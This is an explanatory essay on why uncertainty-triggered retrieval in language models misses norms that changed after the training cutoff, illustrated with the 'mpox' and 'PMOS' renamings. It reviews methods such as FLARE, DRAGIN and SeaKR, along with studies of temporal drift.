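# When a language model should look up a norm it does not know has changed

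## What happens when a norm changes after a model is trained?

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. The training text includes little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. People keep using the model for months or years after that date, while its weights stay the same.

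A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up. This includes the capital of Peru and the way a letter of condolence usually opens, and all of it dates from the training cutoff or earlier. Many assistants can also use retrieval, which means fetching outside text, usually by web search, and giving it to the model before it answers. The fetched text is added to the input and affects the model's predictions just as the user's own words do, without changing the weights.

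Searching takes time and money, and the results can be poor, so many systems search for only some questions. The rule or signal that determines when to search is the trigger. In uncertainty-triggered retrieval, the system searches only when a measure of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. In always-on retrieval, it searches for every question. Date-aware prompting gives the model today's date, and often its knowledge cutoff, and leaves it to decide whether to search. A system could also search based on how likely the answer is to have changed. This requires an estimate of the survival probability, the chance that what held at the cutoff still holds today.

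A standard of conduct or wording can change after a model's training cutoff, and the model may still state the old one with full confidence. If nothing in the user's request points to a change, which of these designs, if any, would look up the current standard?

### Warnings from 2021

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) found that language models are worse at predicting text written after their training data ends. They trained models on news and scientific abstracts up to September 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared these with models of the same design, trained on the same amount of text but with articles from the test years mixed in. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). The models with older text did about 6% worse on one news collection, 8% worse on the abstracts and 16%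 worse on a larger news collection, and the gap widened as the test articles moved further from the end of training. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, since a smaller model trained with recent text could outperform one 60% larger trained without it.

All of this concerns language prediction and some factual question answering. It touches on norms only in a remark that the model did poorly on terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", which are tied to changes in public attitudes.

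In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) argued that a model may preserve the norms and values of the time it was trained, even as society changes. For example, doctors and lawyers were once "he" by default, but now they may be "he", "she" or "they". They also described a possible loop in which people pick up dated usage from models and write it into the text that trains later models. They did not test this argument experimentally, but cited perplexity results from Lazaridou and colleagues as evidence that models become outdated. They proposed continually updating the model with later data. Retrieval takes less work because the system can look up the norm without changing the model's weights, but something has to trigger the search.

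### Which questions about norms can a search answer?

A norm here means a shared or official standard for what people should do or say, such as a rule of etiquette, a recommended term or a professional guideline. A normative question is a request whose good answer depends on a norm, whether or not the request mentions it. For example, "May I bring a guest if the wedding invitation names only me?" is a normative question, and so is "Write a reply accepting this wedding invitation for two", although the second looks like a routine writing task.

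What the accepted standard is now and what is right are separate questions. Somebody has usually written down the accepted standard, so a search can find it. A search can also find the arguments about what is right and who makes them, but it cannot settle by itself who has the better case. Retrieval can therefore only be expected to keep a model up to date on the accepted standard. A model that has found the current standard may still have grounds to depart from it, or to mention that some people reject it, but it needs to know the current standard to do either sensibly.

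### From "monkeypox" to "mpox"

On November 28, 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended "mpox" as the preferred name for the disease monkeypox, with a one-year transition during which both names would be used (WHO, 2022). WHO had received reports of racist and stigmatizing language during that year's outbreak, and a number of countries and individuals had asked it to find a way to change the name. It said it would use the new term and encouraged others to do the same. The change applied only to the disease, because a separate committee names viruses. WHO's *Mpox* (2024), a public Q&A page, uses "mpox" for the illness and still uses "monkeypox virus" for its cause, so a correct text can contain both words.

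Now take a model whose training text ends in September 2022, two months before the announcement, and give it two requests:

- "Is monkeypox still the recommended name?"
- "Draft a clinic notice about monkeypox vaccination."

The question about the recommended name is a direct probe: it asks whether something has changed. Its "still" is a temporal cue, a word that suggests the answer may no longer be what it was, and a model with a search tool has good reason to search even if its memory supplies a firm yes. The clinic notice is an indirect probe. Its right answer depends on the change without mentioning it. It looks like a writing task, and if anything in it seems to need checking, that is who should get the vaccine and when. The user has also supplied the old name, which the model is likely to repeat. A notice headed "Monkeypox vaccination" would have been fine in September 2022. By WHO's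 recommendation it is now a stale answer, meaning one that was right at the knowledge cutoff and is wrong now. (The renaming is a matter of record; the model's behavior here is an illustration, not a test result.)

The system might still find out by luck. If it looks up who should get the vaccine, it may well land on a page like WHO's, which gives the advice under the new name, "mpox". Having that word in the model's input helps. Lazaridou and colleagues examined words that were new or suddenly frequent in their test articles. Perplexity was about 695 at such a word's first appearance in an article and about 76 at its second, if the first was still in the text available to the model. If it was not, perplexity at the second appearance was above 2,700. So a model can copy a word it never learned once that word is in its input. I would be cautious about applying this to norms, if only because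 a word like "Novichok", which was on their list, did not replace an older one. "Mpox" replaces a name used since 1970, and a model may have the new word in its input and still write the old one.

A model with the September cutoff still has some warning that the name might change. NPR's *In 2022, the name 'monkeypox' was nixed* (2025) recounts that New York City's health commissioner wrote to WHO in the summer of 2022 to ask for a quick change of name. In August, a group of experts convened by WHO renamed the variants of the virus. The training text could therefore contain the dispute but not its outcome.

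The norm is WHO's, and not everyone follows it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did at first. On the day of the announcement, Mermin (2022), in *CDC Changes Monkeypox Terminology to Mpox*, encouraged all the agency's partners to use the new term in documents and public-facing communications, which would include a clinic notice. US agencies later returned to "monkeypox". NPR found that they had done so by August 28, 2025, and found no official announcement or explanation of the change. The CDC still uses "monkeypox" in a patient fact sheet (CDC, 2026) and on its general page, *About Monkeypox*.

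The same heading therefore departs from WHO's recommendation but matches current US federal usage. For a clinic in Ohio that follows the CDC, the outdated model would be one from 2024 that had learned to write "mpox", and it would have had even less evidence of a change, because nobody announced it. A search can establish who recommends which name, but not whose recommendation the clinic should follow. Several of the infectious disease specialists NPR interviewed thought the US reversal was a mistake. "The recommended name" therefore has to mean the name WHO recommends.

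### A change from May 2026

Models with later cutoffs have had plenty of time to learn "mpox", but a more recent renaming puts them in the same position as the model from September 2022. On May 12, 2026, Australia's Monash University, which led the effort, announced in *Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome* (2026) that polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS) is now called polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS). This hormonal condition affects about one woman in eight. The name changed partly because pathological ovarian cysts are not a feature of the condition, and partly because the narrow focus on the ovaries contributed to missed diagnoses and stigma.

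According to the terminology update from MCHRI (2026), the research center at Monash behind the project, the international guideline for the condition adopted the new name in May 2026. Both names will coexist for three years, and the guideline's 2028 edition will use only PMOS. The diagnostic criteria and treatment advice have not changed.

The change is easy to miss because it affects only the name. Suppose someone asks a model with a 2025 cutoff for a leaflet for patients newly diagnosed with PCOS. The medical content may be faultless, and a doctor who checks it against the treatment recommendations will find nothing to correct, but the name will be out of date. During the transition, using "PCOS" alone is not exactly an error, though a better leaflet would give both names. Once the 2028 edition is out, using "PCOS" alone will be outdated by the guideline's own standard.

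Here too, there were signs beforehand. A US National Institutes of Health workshop recommended a new name in 2012, and the 2023 edition of the guideline repeated the recommendation. It is unclear what a model should conclude from this, because the official criticism suggested that the name might change, but by 2025 more than a decade of criticism had not led to a new one.

### Four cases

These examples differ in whether the norm has changed since the cutoff and whether the model is confident in the version it remembers. Suppose the request, like the clinic notice, contains no temporal cue, and the system searches only when the model is unsure.

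| | The norm has not changed | The norm has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is unsure** | The system searches and confirms what the model remembered, at some cost in time | The system searches and has a chance to find the new norm |
| **The model is confident** | No search, and the answer is right | No search, and the answer is stale: silent norm drift |

Silent norm drift is a change in a norm after a model's knowledge cutoff that neither the user's question nor the model's confidence reveals. If the user asks whether "monkeypox" is still the recommended name, the drift is not silent, even if the model is confident, because the question gives the model a reason to look it up.

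Without searching, a system cannot tell whether a norm it is confident about has changed since its model was trained. Suppose the model's training data ends in September 2022. WHO renamed monkeypox that November, but the model would be the same if WHO had kept the old name, because it would have been trained on the same text. If the model is asked to write a clinic notice about the disease, any measure of uncertainty that depends only on the model and the request must give the same reading in both cases. To find out whether the name has changed, the system has to search for text written after the cutoff.

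Uncertainty can still be useful as a trigger. Norms that people were already disputing at the cutoff may be more likely both to leave a model unsure and to change later, so a system that searches when the model is unsure would catch some of those changes. People were disputing the name "monkeypox" by September 2022, and had been disputing "PCOS" for years. But a model could be quite unsure whether a name will last and have almost no doubt about the next word of a notice that the user has already described as being about monkeypox. Whether the system searches then depends on which of those doubts it measures.

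## How do uncertainty triggers decide when to search?

Nearly all uncertainty triggers share one form. The system computes a score *u*, which should be high when the model is likely to be wrong, and compares it with a threshold θ that the developers have set beforehand:

$$\text{search if } u > \theta$$

The lower the threshold, the more often the system searches. The designs differ mainly in how they compute *u*, and this determines which kinds of uncertainty can trigger a search. Some take the score from the model itself, while others use a stand-in for its uncertainty, such as how obscure the subject is or how complicated the question looks.

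A search takes time and money, and it can also lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions about such things as a person's birthplace or a film's director, and put them to ten models with and without a passage from Wikipedia. For a version of GPT-3, the passage turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. When the passage made the answer wrong, it usually did not contain the right answer. A trigger that could distinguish these two groups of questions would save money and raise accuracy. The experiments on these triggers, including this one, all used questions about facts, and none tested norms.

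### Doubt about a single word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A system with access to these probabilities can detect whether the model had one likely next token or several.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a method called FLARE on these probabilities. It works sentence by sentence:

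1. The model drafts the next sentence from memory.
2. The system checks the probability of each token in the draft. If none falls below θ, the draft stands.
3. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a search query. It either deletes the least probable words or has another model write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the fetched text in its input.

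For a draft sentence *s* made of tokens *w*, the rule is

$$\text{search if } \min_{w \in s} p(w) < \theta$$

Before it writes the first sentence, FLARE searches once using the user's request as the query, whatever the model's confidence. After that, it never searches at θ = 0 and searches for every sentence at θ = 1. Jiang and colleagues set θ to 0.8 for three of their four tasks and 0.4 for the fourth.

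Step 3 deletes words the model is unsure of because a wrong guess in the query can bring up misleading pages. If the model drafts a sentence placing Joe Biden at the wrong university, a query without the university's name is more likely to find the right one. This only works on errors the model is unsure of, since a confident error stays in the query.

FLARE did well on questions that require finding several facts in turn. On one dataset of such questions, like "Why did the founder of Versus die?", a GPT-3.5 model got 28.2% exactly right without searching, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. On yes-or-no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?", a single search at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy on those questions fell when the threshold made the system search for more than half of its sentences. FLARE did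 not significantly improve results on a set of conversations or on a set of open-ended questions that call for long explanations.

The rule treats all tokens alike. If the model's probability is split between "at" and "in", FLARE searches just as it would over the name of a drug. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, addressed this by giving each token a score with three factors:

$$\text{score}_i = H_i \times a_{\max}(i) \times s_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v) \log p_i(v)$$

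*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities at position *i*, taken over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. The factor *a* measures how much the later text depends on the token at position *i*. It is the largest attention weight that any later position gives that token, where an attention weight is the share that one position has in the model's computation at another. The factor *s* is 0 for stop words such as "the" and "at", and 1 for everything else.

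The system searches when any token's score exceeds the threshold. It then cuts the text off at that token, builds a query from the earlier words with the highest attention weights, and has the model continue with the fetched documents in its input. On four datasets of factual and commonsense questions, Su and colleagues reported better results than with FLARE or searches at fixed intervals.

### Doubt about a whole answer

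A system can also score the answer as a whole. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, have the model answer from memory and average the uncertainty over the answer's *T* tokens:

$$u = -\frac{1}{T} \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

The uncertainty score is 0 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probabilities fall. The thresholds were 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Even the loosest corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.99, so the system searches unless the model is nearly certain.

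Chen and colleagues also state when a search is worth making:

$$P_{\text{ret}} \times P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}}$$

The left side is the chance that the search finds the right passage, multiplied by the chance that the model then uses it correctly. The right side is the chance that the model answers correctly from parametric memory. Nobody can observe that chance for a single question, so the system uses *u* to estimate it.

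On five question sets, the method got 37.9% of answers exactly right with a 7-billion-parameter model, against 35.8% for always searching. With a 72-billion-parameter model, it got 40.5% against 38.8%. The trigger accounts for only part of the gain, because the method also selects documents differently. The method did not save many searches, since it still searched on 92% of the questions with the small model and 75% with the large one.

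Chen and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a question needed a search. The small model answered yes for 0.1% of questions and the large one for 51%. Searching only when the large model answered yes gave slightly lower accuracy than always searching.

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to each token. The system samples several answers to the same question and scores the model's uncertainty by how scattered their hidden states are. An earlier version of the paper (2024) describes a loop in which the system uses this score before each reasoning step to decide whether to search. It stores any passages it finds for use in the final answer.

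The system also uses this score to choose among the retrieved passages, keeping the one that most reduces the model's uncertainty. That makes sense for a fact the model has partly learned. When a norm has changed, it might select the wrong passage, because a page with the old name could reduce the model's uncertainty more than a page with a new name that was not in its training data. This is a guess, as Yao and colleagues tested the design only on factual questions.

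### Stand-ins for uncertainty

The trigger that Mallen and colleagues proposed does not consult the model at all. They had found that models remember well-known subjects far better than obscure ones: GPT-3 was right on 35% of all their questions but on only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. So their system identifies the subject of the question and looks up how many views its Wikipedia page gets in a month. It searches if the number is below a threshold, with a separate threshold for each type of question:

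$$\text{search if } \text{views}(\text{subject}) < \tau_{\text{type}}$$

The best system with this trigger reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. The trigger also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Stronger models needed fewer searches. GPT-3 searched on 40% of the questions in one configuration, while much smaller models searched on almost all of them.

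Unlike the other signals, page views come from outside the model, so they can reflect events after its knowledge cutoff. But an outbreak or a much-discussed renaming would send more people to a disease's Wikipedia page, and the higher count would make the rule less likely to trigger a search, when it should be more likely to.

*Adaptive-RAG* (2024) uses a question's complexity to decide when to search. A small language model sorts incoming questions into those that need no search, one search, or several in succession. The developers generated its training labels automatically, partly from which strategy had produced the right answer and partly from the dataset a question came from, since some datasets consist of multi-step questions. A question's complexity has little to do with whether its answer has changed. For example, a request for a short clinic notice looks simple whether or not WHO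 has renamed the disease.

*Self-RAG* (2023) trains the model to decide when to search. As the model writes, it also produces special tokens, one of which indicates whether to retrieve (yes, no or continue). Others indicate whether a fetched passage is relevant and how well it supports what the model has written. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, a separate critic model inserted these tokens into more than 150,000 training examples before the main model was trained on them.

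This is more a learned habit than a measurement of uncertainty. The model learns which kinds of text the critic marks as needing a search, and these may not match what the model itself is unsure of. In principle, developers could use the same procedure to teach a model to search before drafting anything that depends on a recommended term, even when it is confident. They would need training examples in which the critic had marked such requests.

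### Thirty-five methods compared

The developers of each method tested it in their own way. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods under one setup. Eight were published systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR and Adaptive-RAG, and 27 were general measures of uncertainty. The tests used one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 500 questions from each of six factual datasets. Questions in three of the datasets need one fact, and those in the other three need several steps.

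Besides accuracy and cost, they measured what they call self-knowledge, which is how well a method's score separates questions the model can answer without searching from those it cannot. They report this as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the six datasets. Mean entropy, in the last row, is the entropy *H* averaged over the tokens of the answer.

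| Method | Self-knowledge (AUROC) | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.51–0.62 | 2.1–5.1 | 1.4–4.1 |
| DRAGIN | 0.46–0.58 | 4.1–6.3 | 2.1–3.2 |
| SeaKR | 0.37–0.78 | 9.9–14.6 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.49–0.71 | 1.5–5.2 | 0.5–3.6 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62–0.74 | 1.3–2.0 | 0.3–1.0 |

The plain average identified what the model knew better than most of the elaborate systems did, and it used a fraction of the compute. SeaKR scored highest on all three single-fact datasets but below chance on one of the multi-step datasets.

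DRAGIN is unusual because it did well on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, even though its uncertainty score was barely better than chance (0.52) at separating questions the model knew from those it didn't. It got 66.6% right, compared with 63.6% for never searching and 61.0% for always searching. Its accuracy must come more from something else, perhaps the quality of its queries or its two or three searches per question. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a trigger fires at the right moments.

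Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that simple uncertainty measures beat the published systems on single-fact questions and perform comparably on multi-step ones. The second conclusion overstates some of the results. On the dataset with the Versus question, accuracy was 38.4% with the best simple measure and 45.6% with DRAGIN, probably because the simple measures allowed at most one search.

The researchers tuned the uncertainty measures on one dataset and tested them on another. Accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the ability to tell known from unknown questions often fell further. This limits what we can learn from the study about norms, because a request to draft a notice is much less like a quiz question than one quiz is like another.

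The other feature is the age of the text searched, a collection of Wikipedia passages that other researchers had prepared by 2020. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so a search could return only text older than the model. The experiment can therefore show how well a trigger detects what the model never learned or cannot recall, but not whether it detects what has changed since the model was trained.

### When does a confidence trigger pay off?

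A trigger that skips half the searches should do better than skipping half at random. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) makes that comparison, which earlier studies had mostly left out. In its system, the model first answers from memory, and the average log-probability of that answer determines whether the model then reads zero, one or five passages. The paper compares this with policies that ignore the question and retrieve either a fixed number of passages or a random number with the same average. The tests used two Qwen3 models and about 2,000 short factual questions in each of seven settings.

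When the budget allowed an average of only half a passage per question, the confidence trigger performed best in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With one passage or more per question, its advantage nearly disappeared where the passages were good. An advantage of up to 5.1 points remained in some of the settings where the system searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages and often found the wrong ones.

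How much a trigger can improve accuracy depends on two rates. The rescue rate is the share of questions that the model gets wrong from memory but right after reading, and the harm rate is the share it gets right from memory but wrong after reading. Even with no limit on searches, a perfect trigger can beat the better of "always search" and "never search" by at most the smaller of these rates. For the smaller model on TriviaQA, five good passages gave a rescue rate of 33.7% and a harm rate of 3.7%, so always searching was already close to the best possible. With five passages from the large index, the rates were 14.7% and 13.2%, so a trigger could improve accuracy much more.

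Confidence predicted fairly well whether a first passage would help or hurt (AUROC 0.63 to 0.74), but it barely predicted whether five passages would be better than one (0.44 to 0.58).

The trigger also takes time, because the model has to write an answer from memory before the system can decide whether to search. On TriviaQA with the large index, the smaller model needed 107 milliseconds for that first answer, against 132 for fetching one passage and answering with it. To be faster than a system that always read one passage, a system with the trigger had to skip the search on at least 73% to 96% of questions, depending on which of the seven settings was tested. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took equally long, the trigger kept its advantage in three settings, skipping most searches in each. Where a confidence trigger saves enough time to be worth using, it therefore leaves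 most confident answers unchecked, including any that rely on outdated norms.

### The clinic notice under FLARE's rule

Suppose the model from the earlier example, whose training text ends in September 2022, is asked to draft the clinic notice about monkeypox vaccination and writes "Monkeypox vaccination is available at this clinic." The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

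| Monkeypox | vaccination | is | available | at | this | clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The lowest value is 0.86. With the threshold at 0.8, no token falls below it, so the draft stands and no search follows. The outdated word has the second-highest probability of the seven, which is plausible because the user has just supplied it and the training text used it for decades. (The calculation leaves out FLARE's opening search on the user's request, which might well turn up "mpox". That search happens whatever the model's confidence, so it is a small piece of always-on retrieval.)

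Suppose instead that "this" had a probability of 0.6, because "our clinic" would fit nearly as well. FLARE would then search, with a query about monkeypox vaccination, and could find a page that says "mpox". The notice might come out right because the model was uncertain whether to write "this" or "our". DRAGIN gives stop words a score of 0, so uncertainty about "this" would not make it search. Triggers that are better at ignoring trivial uncertainty make fewer of these lucky searches.

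Under the formula from *Decide Then Retrieve*, the original seven numbers give *u* ≈ 0.06. That is above even the highest threshold, 0.01, so this system would search. But Chen and colleagues set those thresholds for short factual answers, and a sentence in a notice can be worded in many ways, which raises *u* whatever the subject. The name "Monkeypox" is not what makes *u* high, since leaving it out raises the average to about 0.07. A threshold this low would make the system search on almost any piece of free writing, with nearly the same drawbacks as searching every time.

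Each version treats the model's confidence in the old name as a reason not to look it up, which assumes that confident answers are correct. Jiang and colleagues justify their rule by observing that large models tend to be well calibrated (answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time) and that low probability often indicates missing knowledge. But the rule also requires high probability to indicate knowledge. A probability of 0.98 for "monkeypox" was reasonable in September 2022. Two months later WHO recommended replacing the name, but the model still gave it 0.98.

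Chen and colleagues' condition for searching still works in this case. Once the norm has changed, the chance that the model is right from memory is close to zero, so the model should search under that condition. The mistake is estimating that chance from the model's confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, for AI systems that act over many steps, part of the uncertainty comes from a changing environment and cannot be found by examining the model.

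Better calibration does not solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues rescaled their confidence scores to match the model's actual accuracy much more closely, and the system made exactly the same decisions in all 50 combinations they checked. Rescaling changes the scores but keeps the questions in the same order, so the same questions fall above the threshold. An outdated answer that ranked among the most confident before rescaling would still rank there afterward.

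For requests like this one, searching at random would work better than searching only when the model is unsure. Searching on a random half of all requests would look up about half of the outdated names that the model is confident about, while the uncertainty trigger would look up none of them. The trigger could still be more accurate overall, because most of what a model is confident about has not changed.

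## Why does a model stay confident in an outdated answer?

An answer from parametric memory is right today if it was right at the knowledge cutoff and has not gone out of date since. Its chance of being right is therefore roughly a product:

$$P(\text{right today}) \approx P(\text{right at the cutoff}) \times \text{survival probability}$$

Take a model that gives the old name of a disease a probability of 0.98. Suppose that this is a fair estimate of the chance that the name was right at the cutoff, and that the name had a 0.70 chance of lasting until today. The answer then has a 0.69 chance of being right. An uncertainty trigger compares its threshold with 0.98, because the survival probability is not part of its calculation. (The product is approximate because a wrong answer can become right later. In this example, that could add at most 0.02.)

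Leaving out survival also ranks questions in the wrong order for lookup. Suppose the same model gives a probability of 0.75 to its answer about a minor poet's birthplace. Birthplaces do not change, so the chance that this answer is right today is still 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the system looks up the poet and skips the disease, although the disease answer is more likely to be wrong. The model's overconfidence about the disease grows with time. If the disease name's survival probability is 0.70 after two years and falls by the same proportion every two years, it is 0.49 after four, and the answer's chance of being right is 0.48, while the model's confidence is still 0.98.

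*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) measured this effect on factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. It graded systems trained on answers from 2018 against the right answers for 2021, which differed for 48% of the questions. The accuracy of a model that answered from memory fell from 36.0% to 17.4%. Multiplying 36.0% by 0.52, the share of answers that had not changed, predicts 18.7%, which is close to the measured accuracy. A second system, which searched a collection of text as old as its training data, fell from 37.9% to 17.1%.

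The systems' confidence did not fall with their accuracy. For the model that answered from memory, the average gap between the two doubled from 0.13 on the 2018 answers to 0.26 on the 2021 answers. Zhang and Choi also set a confidence threshold at which 55% of the accepted answers were right in 2018. Only 27% of the answers above that threshold were right when judged by the 2021 answers. They then set the confidence to zero on every question whose answer had changed, which in practice would require looking the answers up. The gap shrank to 0.12, about the same as in 2018. So the model's confidence was still a good estimate of what had been right in 2018, and nearly all the new error came from not accounting for answers that had since changed.

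### Two histories, one training text

A better measure of uncertainty could take survival into account, but only up to a point. A model trained on text up to September 2022 has the same weights in a history where WHO renames monkeypox that November as in one where it does not (or, since training involves some chance, the same odds of ending up with any given weights). Write *D* for the training text, *W(D)* for the weights and *x* for the user's request. Any score that a system computes from the model and the request has the form

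$$\text{score} = g\big(W(D),\, x\big)$$

*D* and *x* are the same in both histories, so the score is too. This holds for any function *g*, whether the score is based on token probabilities, the spread of several sampled answers or anything extracted from the model's hidden states.

The score can still be a forecast. Besides the dispute over "monkeypox", the training text could include many earlier cases in which an official body did or did not give way to a campaign for a new name. A good forecaster in September 2022 might have given the name a 0.6 chance of lasting two more years, but that estimate would have been the same whether or not the name later changed. Across many norms, forecasts like this can do much better than chance at separating those that change from those that last, but they cannot show whether a particular norm has changed.

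Some changes are easy to forecast because somebody has scheduled them. The international guideline for the condition formerly called PCOS will use only "PMOS" starting with its 2028 edition. A model trained on text from June 2026 could work out that a leaflet written in 2029 should use the new name, if it had the current date.

The argument depends on the model's training text, which a single cutoff date describes poorly. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding when a model's training data ends, found that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. A model may therefore have been trained on some text about a change that happened after its supposed cutoff. Earlier work that *LLMLagBench* describes found that duplicated and outdated web pages can also make a model's knowledge older than its stated cutoff.

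### Do models register which facts change?

If models were less confident about the kinds of facts that tend to change, an uncertainty trigger would partly reflect the survival probability. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MuLan* with about 47,000 factual queries and six 7-billion-parameter models. The queries covered 35 relations, such as a country's capital or a footballer's club. Some relations have one fixed answer, some have several fixed answers (such as the countries that border France), and some have answers that change over time.

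All six models were less confident about changeable facts, but sometimes only slightly. Llama-2-Chat, a model tuned for conversation, gave its answers an average probability of 0.88 for relations with one fixed answer, 0.83 for those with several and 0.79 for changeable ones. Some of the lower confidence may reflect poor recall, because the model was also much less accurate on the changeable facts. A drop from 0.83 to 0.79 is small when the chance that a coach or minister is still in the job may have halved.

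The hidden states contained more information about whether a fact can change. Fierro and colleagues trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, to separate changeable from fixed facts. They tested it on relations it had not seen in training. When the fixed facts had several answers, the probe's accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across the six models, compared with 0.60 for a classifier that used only the words of the question templates. Random labels for the relations were much harder to train the probe on, so it was probably detecting something real about changeability.

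A model can thus contain information about how likely a kind of fact is to change, while its confidence hardly reflects that information. Such information would help estimate how long head coaches typically last, but it would not show that a particular club had replaced its coach.

### Five kinds of answers

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model's hidden states show whether a stored fact has changed since training, in a form that measures of uncertainty cannot detect. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns something. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. They put the questions to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, and compared the answers with dated records from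 Wikidata, a public database.

A question counts as changed, or "drifted", if the correct holder for the year in the question took over after the model's cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues sort the answers into five states. The examples below come from Llama-2, whose cutoff is September 2022, and the counts cover all six models.

| State | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model answers | Example | Answers |
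|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Bank of England, 2014: Carney | 2,615 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (right: Sharp) | 1,903 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (right: Luis Enrique) | 454 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (right: Shapiro) | 396 |
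| Confabulation | Yes | A name that appears nowhere in the record | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (right: Jelavić) | 2,139 |

The label "stale-recall" is confusing. The main text describes these answers as right at the cutoff and wrong now, like the stale answers discussed so far, but the sorting rule in the appendix covers answers that were already wrong at the cutoff. For example, Thomas Tuchel left Paris Saint-Germain in 2020, nearly two years before Llama-2's training text ends. The stale answers of interest here are labeled "obsolete-current" and make up only 13% of the wrong answers to changed questions.

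For each model, Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether the question had changed. It reads the hidden state *h* at the first token of the model's answer:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on some facts and tested it on others. Changed answers are concentrated in recent years, so a probe could score well just by picking up the year in the question. To limit this, they used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. They then compared the probe with methods based on uncertainty or correctness:

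| Method | Basis | Mean AUROC for changed against unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Spread of probability over the next token | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden-state probe for correctness | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden-state probe for uncertainty | 0.57 |
| Drift probe | Hidden-state probe trained on drift labels | 0.89 |

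The methods not trained on drift labels averaged between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The drift probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95, depending on the model.

Elbadry and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the gap. The drift probe's weights are nearly perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes, with cosines of at most 0.14 (0 means perpendicular). Removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states changed the drift probe's AUROC by no more than 0.001. They conclude from this that methods based on uncertainty or correctness cannot detect drift "by construction".

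The independence is good evidence that the drift probe is not just another confidence score. But a confidence score could be useful too, because two quantities can lie along different directions in a model and still be correlated. Elbadry and colleagues found weak correlations, up to 0.20, between the drift and uncertainty scores. The two histories give a simpler reason to expect a confidence score to miss changes. Confidence in what was true at the cutoff and the chance of a change since then are separate quantities, wherever the model stores them.

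### Why did entropy score near chance?

The reported entropies seem hard to reconcile with the near-chance results. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. If stale recalls are clearly less certain than correct answers, it should be possible to distinguish them by entropy at least some of the time.

The near-chance AUROC scores come from comparing all changed questions with all unchanged ones, and made-up answers dominate both groups. They account for 72% of the wrong answers to changed questions. Among the unchanged questions, 73% of answers fall into a catch-all class of wrong answers that Elbadry and colleagues call stable confabulation. (These counts include all years, while the AUROC test used only years after the cutoff.) A model that makes up a name is likely to be unsure of its answer regardless of whether the post has changed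 hands.

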